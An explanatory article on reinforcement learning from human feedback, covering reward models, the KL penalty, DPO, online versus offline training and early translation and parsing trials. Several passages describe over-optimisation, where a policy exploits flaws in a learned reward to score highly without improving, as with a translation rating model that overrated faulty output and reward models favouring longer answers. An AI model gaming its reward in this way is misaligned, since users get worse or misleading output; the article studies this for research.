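# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language tasks: conversation, summarisation and language understanding

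## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pieces of text. People read two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score higher. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other assistants have used it since.

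In reinforcement learning, which predates RLHF, a program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) for how they turned out, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Sometimes the reward is easy to write down. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and nothing otherwise. Nobody has a comparable rule for a good summary, or for good advice to someone panicking about a presentation, so RLHF learns one from human choices.

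### From continuing text to answering

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but when given a question, it often doesn't answer it. After "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because the text could plausibly be a list of questions.

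Lambert shows how the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but only Tülu 3 gave a usable answer. This is a single example chosen to make a point, and Tülu 3 had been through several kinds of further training, so the difference can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

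After pretraining, the first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or select good responses to a range of prompts, and the model again learns to predict the next token, this time only on those responses. After a few thousand examples, it reliably answers in the format of an assistant.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several limits of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym, since both depart from the example. It also pushes the model towards every example, including the poor ones. In use, the model continues its own text and may drift into situations that the human-written examples never covered. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model one token at a time towards a given response, while RLHF's training on comparisons works on the whole response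 and includes examples of what to avoid.

### Checkable answers and answers judged by quality

How much this matters depends on the task. In a language understanding task, the model reads a text and gives a short answer that someone can check. In sentiment classification, for example, it classifies a film review as positive or negative. In entailment, it determines whether one statement follows from another, such as whether "the bakery on the street was shut" follows from "every shop on the street was shut". Each example has one right label, so the natural score is the share of labels the model gets right.

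Summaries and advice have no single correct label. Two good summaries of the same article may have almost no sentences in common, yet a reader can still tell either of them from a bad one. Understanding tasks differ from generation tasks mainly in how they are scored, rather than in subject matter. The same article can be used for an understanding task, such as "Does this article state that the mayor resigned?", or a generation task, such as "Summarise this article".

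Research datasets have consisted largely of tasks with checkable answers, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its early instruction-following models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of them, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. Those customers were mostly trying out one company's models on a test page, so the exact shares deserve little weight now. Even so, the mismatch is large enough that a model can do well on public tests when nobody has measured how well it handles most of what people ask of it.

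The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). The paper that introduced it, *ROUGE* (2004), describes four versions, which count the single words, runs of words or pairs of words that a machine summary shares with summaries written by people. BLEU, its counterpart for translation, measures how many of the word sequences in a machine's output occur in professional translations of the same sentence, with a deduction for output that is too short. Such scores can follow human ratings reasonably well when averaged over a large test set, but they can be badly wrong on a single text.

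Suppose the human reference summary is "The council closed the bridge for repairs," and a model produces "Officials shut the crossing so engineers could fix it." The model's summary is good, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the". The simplest version of ROUGE measures the fraction of the reference's words that reappear in the summary, so this one scores one in seven, or about 0.14. The nonsense sentence "The bridge closed the council for repairs" contains all seven words and scores a perfect 1.

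Taking word order into account helps only in some cases. Lin (2004), the paper that presented ROUGE, used "police killed the gunman" as the reference and showed that "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score when ROUGE counts short runs of words. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, scores the first sentence higher (three words against two). It does not help with the example of the officials and the crossing, because a paraphrase shares few words with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues call ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and cite several earlier studies that found it poorly correlated with human judgement.

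For mathematics problems and code, developers can do better by having a program check the final answer and using the result as the reward. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has become the fastest-developing part of the training that follows pretraining, and RLHF is now one stage among several. RLHF is now used largely for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, emphasis, and whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it.

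### Collecting comparisons

RLHF has three steps and usually starts with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the first step, developers collect several outputs for each prompt in a set. These may come from the current model, earlier versions of it, or people. Paid labellers then judge which outputs are better.

Labellers can compare more than two outputs at a time. Stiennon and colleagues showed them pairs of summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeller can produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once. However, these pairs share responses, so they provide less information than the same number of separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model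 overfitted (it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern) after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

"Human preference" here means the judgement of a particular group of people applying a particular standard. Labellers follow instructions that define what counts as better. For the summaries, they judged how faithfully the text conveyed the original post to someone who could read only the summary. Labellers rarely wrote the prompts themselves, so they have to guess what the writer wanted.

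### Fitting the reward model

The second step turns the comparisons into a scoring function. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. This is the reward model. For each comparison, training lowers the following loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, preferred) and r(x, rejected) are the reward model's scores for the output the labeller chose and the one the labeller rejected. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss over all comparisons.

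The sigmoid comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward turns that fraction into the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. The better output is more likely to win but not certain to, which roughly matches how labellers choose.

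If the preferred output in a pair has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts a 69% chance that a labeller would make this choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other output, the probability would have been 31% and the loss about 1.17. Equal rewards would have given a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.69. The loss is large when the model is confident and wrong, and it approaches zero as the reward difference grows in favour of the preferred output. A difference of 3, for example, gives a loss of about 0.05.

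The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same 69%, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing without a fixed zero point. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both shifted their scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero. On that scale, a reward of 1.2 means that the reward model scored the text higher than the average human-written example.

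### Training the policy

The third step trains the language model again. The literature calls the model the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions, which here are tokens. The policy receives a prompt and writes a complete output, the reward model gives that output a single score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. No labeller takes part in this loop, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very large number of outputs.

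The obvious danger is that the reward model is only an imitation of the labellers. A policy that trains hard enough against it will tend to find texts that score well for bad reasons, and its score can keep rising while human opinion of its outputs falls. This is over-optimisation. The standard safeguard is to deduct a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

R is the reward that the policy actually trains on for prompt x and output y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy would write y in response to x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the SFT model, frozen as it was at the start of training. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily departures from the SFT model are penalised. The average of log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard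 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

With β at 0.05 and a log ratio of 8, the deduction is 0.4, which lowers a reward of 1.2 to 0.8. A log ratio of 8 means that the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write this exact text. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a 40-token summary reaches this ratio when the policy gives each token a probability about a fifth higher, on average, than the SFT model does.

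The penalty can change which output the policy learns to favour. Suppose a rival output scores 1.0 with a log ratio of 2. With β at 0.05, the penalty reduces its score to 0.9, and the policy learns to favour it over the output that the reward model scored higher. With β at 0.01, the rival falls behind again, with 0.98 against 1.12. Lowering β lets the policy move further from imitation to raise its score, including by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

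Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, so that the model's scores have some basis. Lambert reports that many developers switch the penalty off when the reward comes from a verifiable check. This fits the second reason, since unusual wording around a sum doesn't affect whether the sum is correct.

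Most of the early work adjusts the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples outputs and then makes tokens more probable if they led to a better reward than expected and less probable if they led to a worse one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method's distinguishing feature, clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for a very large change in one update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Preference-based fine-tuning is the broader term that covers RLHF, DPO and related methods.

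Developers can repeat the three steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. New comparisons are important because the policy's outputs change during training, and the text in the old comparisons gradually stops resembling them.

### Two claims about the results

RLHF is often said to make a language model's answers more relevant to what the person asked and to teach the model to reject inappropriate requests. The formulas include no term for relevance or refusal, so if RLHF has these effects, they come from the labellers. The labellers must have preferred answers that kept to the question, and polite refusals over harmful instructions, often enough for the reward model to learn the pattern. If they had consistently rewarded something else, such as length or a confident tone, the training would have taught that just as efficiently.

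Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions about RLHF. Theory can establish when choices between outputs are enough to recover a reward, but only under assumptions that real labellers may not meet. Trials from 2017 to 2019 tested the idea in translation, parsing, dialogue and summarisation, mostly with small models. Blind comparisons, in which people judge outputs without knowing which system wrote them, are the most direct test of whether readers like the result. However, the training aims at the same preferences, so a win does not show whether the text is also more accurate. Benchmarks with fixed answers can reveal losses of ability that a labeller reading one response would miss. Controlled experiments vary one factor, such as the length of an answer, to find out what people were responding to. Systems in public use handle enormous numbers of real requests, but their developers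 change so many things at once that it is hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to RLHF.

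## Why comparisons can replace a reward that is hard to define

The case for training on comparisons starts with a fault in imitation, whose loss does not distinguish serious errors from minor ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the human writer chose. Suppose a human summary reads "The landlord kept the deposit" and the model gives the last word a probability of 0.6. The loss for that word is about 0.51, whether the model put the other 0.4 on "bond", which means much the same thing, or on "dog", which would be an invention. Stiennon and colleagues give this fault as their first reason for going beyond imitation.

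Poor examples cause a different problem, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces its examples as often as they occur. If a fifth of the human summaries are vague, the best-fitting model is vague about a fifth of the time. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers on the subject. More examples of the same quality wouldn't help, since the model would only match the same mixture more closely.

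The model's drift can also compound during use, because one odd phrase in its own text makes its next choice less reliable, and that choice becomes part of the text it continues. Developers can limit this with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that it can produce repetition.

Training on better examples may not be enough either. Rafailov and colleagues took pairs of summaries that labellers had compared and trained a model to imitate only the preferred ones. This model did not improve significantly on the ordinary SFT model. DPO, which also uses the rejected summaries, did improve on it. The experiment used one dataset and one model of 6 billion parameters, but it suggests that much of the useful information in a comparison is in the difference between the two summaries.

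### Judging and writing

Someone who would struggle to write a clear 40-word account of a quarrel between flatmates can still read two such accounts and pick the better one, without needing a formula for quality or having to explain the choice. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also avoid the problem that labellers use marks out of ten differently. A strict labeller and a generous one may give the same summary a 5 and an 8 while agreeing that it is better than the alternative.

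This is a claim about people, but most of the recent theory concerns a separate claim about what a neural network can learn. Many problems have a generation–verification gap, which means that producing a good output is harder than recognising one. Filling in a Sudoku grid, for example, takes much longer than checking a finished one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maze. A modest number of examples can teach a learner to recognise a good route, because it only needs the rule that the route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one it needs to know which way to turn at every cell.

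### What choices reveal about a reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P that a labeller prefers one output to another is σ(r₁ − r₂). Solving for the difference in reward gives

r₁ − r₂ = log[P/(1 − P)]

Under this model, if labellers choose one summary over another 73% of the time, the preferred summary's reward is higher by about 1. If they choose it 88% of the time, the difference is about 2. The consistency of the choices therefore measures how far apart the outputs are, as well as which is better. This works only if labellers are somewhat inconsistent. If every labeller always chose the same summary, the formula would make the difference infinite, and the data would show only which summary was better.

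The formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons can't fix the zero point of the scores for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter for training, because two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. If labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and there are enough comparisons of the right outputs, comparisons can replace a written definition of the reward.

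### From the penalised reward to DPO

The same mathematics leads to DPO. The last step of RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

over the outputs y that π itself writes. Dividing by −β turns this into a search for the lowest average, without changing which policy comes out best:

log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine:

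log[π(y|x) / (π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The bottom of this fraction would be a probability distribution over outputs if it added up to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible outputs, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the average of log[π(y|x)/π\*(y|x)], minus log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reward and the SFT model, so changing the policy does not affect it. We therefore only need to minimise the first term, the KL divergence between π and π\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*, the SFT model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

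For example, suppose the SFT model writes only two summaries of a post, A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 1 for A and about 7.4 for B, so the best policy writes B about 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for B is about 22,000, and the best policy writes B almost every time.

For real text, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

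r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred|x)/π_SFT(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_SFT(rejected|x)])

In the example with β at 0.5, the difference inside the sigmoid is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.20) − 0.5 × log(0.35/0.80), which comes to 1, the original difference in reward. The policy's own probabilities therefore serve as what is usually called an implicit reward model. Training takes larger steps on pairs that the implicit scores put in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

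With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO summaries. GPT-4's judgements matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other, so it was a usable substitute for human judges. On this evidence, the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning looked unnecessary.

### The equivalence theorem and the online advantage

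Later studies mostly found that online training worked better than offline training. Offline training, such as standard DPO, uses a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance. In online training, the policy writes new text, a reward model scores it, and the policy learns from the scores. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source evidence for the advantage of online training and try to explain it.

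According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a dataset cannot add information about where the data came from. A reward model fitted to human comparisons can therefore lose some of the information they contain but cannot add to it. Having the policy write more text doesn't create new human judgements either.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct likelihood training on the comparisons produce the same policy under two assumptions. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the scoring functions that a policy can represent through its own probabilities, and both stages of training must find their true optimum. Both methods then fit the same comparisons with the same loss over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same scores. The reinforcement learning stage finds the policy closest to the distribution those scores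 imply, and the directly trained policy already is that distribution. In this version of the theorem, the training objective rewards randomness in the output instead of closeness to an SFT model. A second version covers the usual KL penalty and DPO, on the further assumption that the policy can represent the ideal solutions. Neither version depends on how many comparisons there are or which outputs they cover.

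Swamy and colleagues kept their experiments as close to these assumptions as possible. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one extra layer, and learned from the same comparisons. They used DPO as the optimiser in both conditions. For the online condition, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. This is a mild form of online training because they sampled only once, at the start.

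GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and online training won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. Running DPO for twice as long did not account for the difference. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with the value of the training objective, so it was not specific to GPT-4o as a judge.

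### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues use an argument rather than an experiment to answer the possibility that text from the current policy is more useful to learn from. They point out that a reward model trained only on the old comparisons labels the new text, and that in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling any text.

Another proposed cause of the gap is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to its starting point when the comparisons cover too few kinds of output. This probably contributes, but earlier researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing the whole gap, and both conditions in these experiments used the same regulariser.

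Redundant examples might also make it easier to find a good policy, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. The researchers tested this by adding prompts that nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed.

Online training may also do better because reward models make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training still improved the policy after offline DPO, which counts against this explanation. But when online training started from the SFT model, it only roughly matched offline training. Swamy and colleagues find that unsurprising, because the reward model was relabelling much the same summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The result is still awkward for any account in which the reward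 model is the main source of the advantage.

Reward models do perform better on unfamiliar text, which was the last candidate explanation, but they were also better on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. The models that predicted those comparisons best were also the best at picking out good summaries from new samples. The advantage on unfamiliar text therefore needs explaining too, and the explanation has to start with why a separate reward model learns the original comparisons better.

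### The generation–verification gap

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward function for summaries is simpler than a good policy for writing them. A reward model gives the finished text one score. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must reflect how good all the possible continuations would be. The theorem shows that rewards and policies correspond one to one, but deriving the policy from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

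The reward model and the policy in these experiments could represent the same functions, so simplicity helps only if training tends to need fewer examples to find simple functions. Much evidence suggests that neural networks behave this way, although theorists disagree about why. On this account, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward model and the second searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training has to search all policies with the same limited data.

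One piece of supporting evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy selected its best summaries about as well as reward models of equal size, and much larger ones did no better. As a more demanding test, the researchers removed the gap in two ways and checked whether the online advantage also disappeared.

One trial used two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o supplied and ranked the training examples. Writing a summary this short should be about as easy as judging one. Online training now improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

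The other trial used ROUGE-L as the reward to make judging harder. ROUGE-L measures a summary's overlap with a human-written one, so a judge has to know the human-written text, and anyone who knows that text can copy it. Online training did not raise the score. A second pass of offline training raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both results matched the hypothesis's predictions and are the best evidence for it. However, both trials changed more than the gap in difficulty between writing and judging. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one method to outperform another. In the ROUGE-L trial, the reward model was not given the human-written summary that determined the score, so it may have scored summaries poorly, which would remove the online advantage however hard writing is relative to judging. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear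 with enough human comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size the researchers tried. They take this to mean that even the full dataset was far too small.

### A challenge, and a more conditional theory

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation. They agree that the implicit reward model inside a DPO policy often ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model with the same training, but they deny that this is because it must learn to generate answers as well as judge them. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model had one chance in a trillion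 of writing a correct answer, its chance after training could still be only about one in 45 million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no correct routes. A separate reward model distinguished them in 98.0% of pairs.

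Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Raising an implicit reward means raising the probability of particular tokens, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase that uses different ones. A separate reward model works from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, where paraphrases can lie close together. In tests with six language models, implicit reward models did worse than separate ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

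This rules out the crude version of the gap argument, in which a model must be able to write good answers before it can rank them. It leaves open whether the best policy takes more data to learn than the reward does. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which it does in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Suppose an output has d measurable features and only k of them affect the reward. The error of a reward model that exploits this can shrink in proportion to k log d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while the error of DPO shrinks only in proportion to d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these are roughly 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit because the policy's probability for an early token combines the reward with everything that might follow, and this combination no longer depends on just a few features. The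 proof covers only outputs of two tokens, so it gives a reason to expect the same effect in longer texts but does not establish it.

Shi and colleagues also drop the assumption that the models can represent the truth. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on which model is too limited:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Which method does better |
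|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | No | It depends on the case |

Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model matched these predictions. There is thus no general theorem that a separate reward model is better, but one helps when the reward is easy to learn and the policy is not. This may be why Rafailov et al. and Swamy et al. reached different results on the same Reddit data.

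### How fresh the policy's text needs to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that generates the training text to match the latest policy. They never updated it in offline training, updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online training, and updated it after every step in online training. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used mathematics problems, where a program checked the answer, and real requests to ChatGPT, where a reward model scored the response. They also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method related to PPO that compares each response with the average of a group.

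| Training | Mathematics: Math500 accuracy (%) | Open requests: AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Open requests: Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500 and AlpacaEval, offline training achieved only about half the improvement of online DPO. Semi-online training came close to fully online training on both. It lagged on Arena-Hard with updates every 10 steps but scored 49.8 with updates every 5. The text therefore has to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest one.

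These results do not test the explanation based on simple reward models, because the offline and online conditions used the same checker or the same ready-made reward model. They also do not pose the same puzzle as the Reddit experiments, where the fresh text carried no new information about human preferences. Here, a program that checks a new answer adds a fact to the training data, and a reward model built from other people's comparisons also brings in outside information. Online training can evidently help for more than one reason.

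The two kinds of reward were not interchangeable. Training only on open requests cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training with both rewards gave 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. Responses to open requests tended to grow longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for this when choosing which version of each model to test.

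### Labellers who disagree

Everything from the Bradley–Terry formula onwards assumes that one reward function lies behind all the choices. Swamy and colleagues concede that this is not reasonable when the data combine many people's judgements, as any large dataset must. For example, one labeller might rank three summaries, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three summaries the same score, which hides each labeller's clear preferences.

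Disagreement among labellers causes problems even when their preferences don't form a cycle. If 60% of labellers like short answers and 40% like detailed ones, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.41/β), which is more than 3,000 when β is 0.05. A policy that began by writing both styles equally often would end up writing short answers almost every time, even though 40% of labellers prefer detailed ones. This happens because the reward model represents a split between two groups as a small difference in quality that everyone perceives, and training amplifies that difference.

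One remedy is to model the choice between two outputs directly, without scoring either one. The goal is then to find a policy, called a von Neumann winner, that wins at least half the time against any rival. In the example with three labellers, this policy would write each summary a third of the time. This solves the problem of cycles, but a policy that picks at random still doesn't give each reader the summary they prefer.

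### Outputs that people cannot judge

The argument also depends on people being able to recognise a good output. Labellers' random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but mistakes that most labellers share do not. For example, labellers who have no time to check a medical trial will tend to choose a well-written summary that reverses its main finding over a clumsy but accurate one. More comparisons of this kind would only reinforce the reward model's error. Stiennon and colleagues observed in 2020 that invented facts in summaries were fairly easy to spot, and expected more powerful systems to make subtler mistakes.

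The theorems don't rule out this problem, because they define the "true reward" as whatever drives the labellers' choices. A policy can be provably optimal for that reward and still be wrong about the trial. Theory also can't tell us the size of the generation–verification gap for a given task, because nobody has a direct measure of how complex "a good summary" is. Swamy and colleagues had to use the performance of small reward models to infer that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Extending the argument to legal advice or medical questions would require a similar test on those tasks.

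## Early trials in translation, parsing, dialogue and summarisation, 2017 to 2019

Before anyone trained a general assistant on human feedback, researchers tried it on translation, database questions, small talk and summaries. The models were small, and most trials used ratings or yes/no judgements rather than comparisons. People gave different kinds of feedback in different trials, which makes it fairly easy to see what kind a model could learn from.

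### Translation with simulated and real ratings

A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one, so translation was a natural place to start. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used simulated ratings instead of human ones. They first trained German–English and Chinese–English systems by supervised learning, each on just under 190,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once and received one score per translation, which was its BLEU against a reference translation that the system didn't see at this stage.

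The researchers distorted these scores to imitate human ratings. They rounded them to a few levels, like star ratings, and added random noise matched to the spread of ratings in a set of 7,200 translations, each rated by several people. In that set, one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. They also simulated harsh and generous raters by raising the scores to a power, which turned 0.3 into 0.008 at the harshest setting.

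With undistorted scores, average BLEU on the training sentences rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. On new sentences, measured slightly differently, it rose by 1.8 and 0.9. Ratings on a six-level scale worked as well as continuous scores. Noise as large as that of real raters cut the gain on the training sentences by about 30%, and the harshest raters cut it by up to 35%.

These results are encouraging, but the systems had already seen more than 95% of the sentences, with their reference translations, in ordinary training. The simulated noise also averaged out, which made it easier to handle. A simulation can show that an algorithm copes with a certain kind of error, but not whether people make errors of that kind.

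Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used about 148,000 one-to-five-star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave the title for a packet of bean seeds an average of 1 star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Shoppers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the delivery instead of the translation. The annotators also barely agreed with each other, so part of the problem was that product titles, usually strings of keywords, are hard to rate.

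Training on the star ratings did not improve the system's BLEU score, which went from 28.4 to 28.2. Training on randomly assigned ratings also gave 28.2. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions to train the translation system. In this early case of over-optimisation, the predicted ratings rose, but BLEU did not change and the translations needed more editing to match the reference, because the rating model overrated translations with serious faults.

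When the system imitated only the titles with five stars, BLEU rose to about 34.4. A random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and using all the titles gave 34.5. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on product titles, which the system had never seen before, and little of it came from the shoppers' ratings.

Shoppers' searches were more useful as feedback than their opinions. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 records, each pairing a Spanish query with the translated title the shopper clicked on. They rewarded the system for using the shopper's own words in the title. Someone who searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), for example, should see "candado" rather than "cerradura", another word for a lock. Training the system to imitate the logged titles without this reward raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles from 46% to 63%. With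 the reward, the share rose to 68%. The reward made almost no difference to BLEU (34.5 against 34.4).

Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, tried another alternative to unreliable star ratings, in which users highlight a correct part of the translation. They expected this narrower request to depend less on personal interpretation than star ratings, which each user can understand differently.

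Developers of translation systems now use both reward models and logged human corrections. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes a combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against several reward models, one of them trained on human error ratings. Professional translators found the largest model clearly better than its starting model in seven of ten language pairs. In *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), standard DPO on corrections to an older system's output produced no measurable gain, but a modified method raised the share of English–Hindi segments that passed all seven human checks by 13.8 percentage points, with a small loss of accuracy.

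### Checking a database query

Semantic parsing, a language understanding task, turns a question into a formal query that a database can run. The query is either right or wrong, but people still have to supply the correct queries or answers. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, worked with OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map whose query language few people can write. Correct answers are just as hard to collect. For example, the map listed 951 hotels in Paris, too many for a paid worker to count reliably.

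Lawrence and Riezler converted each of their parser's queries into a short list of plain statements about details such as the town and the kind of place being searched for. Users marked each statement as right or wrong. This used the generation–verification gap, because people who could not have written a query could check one in 16.4 seconds on average.

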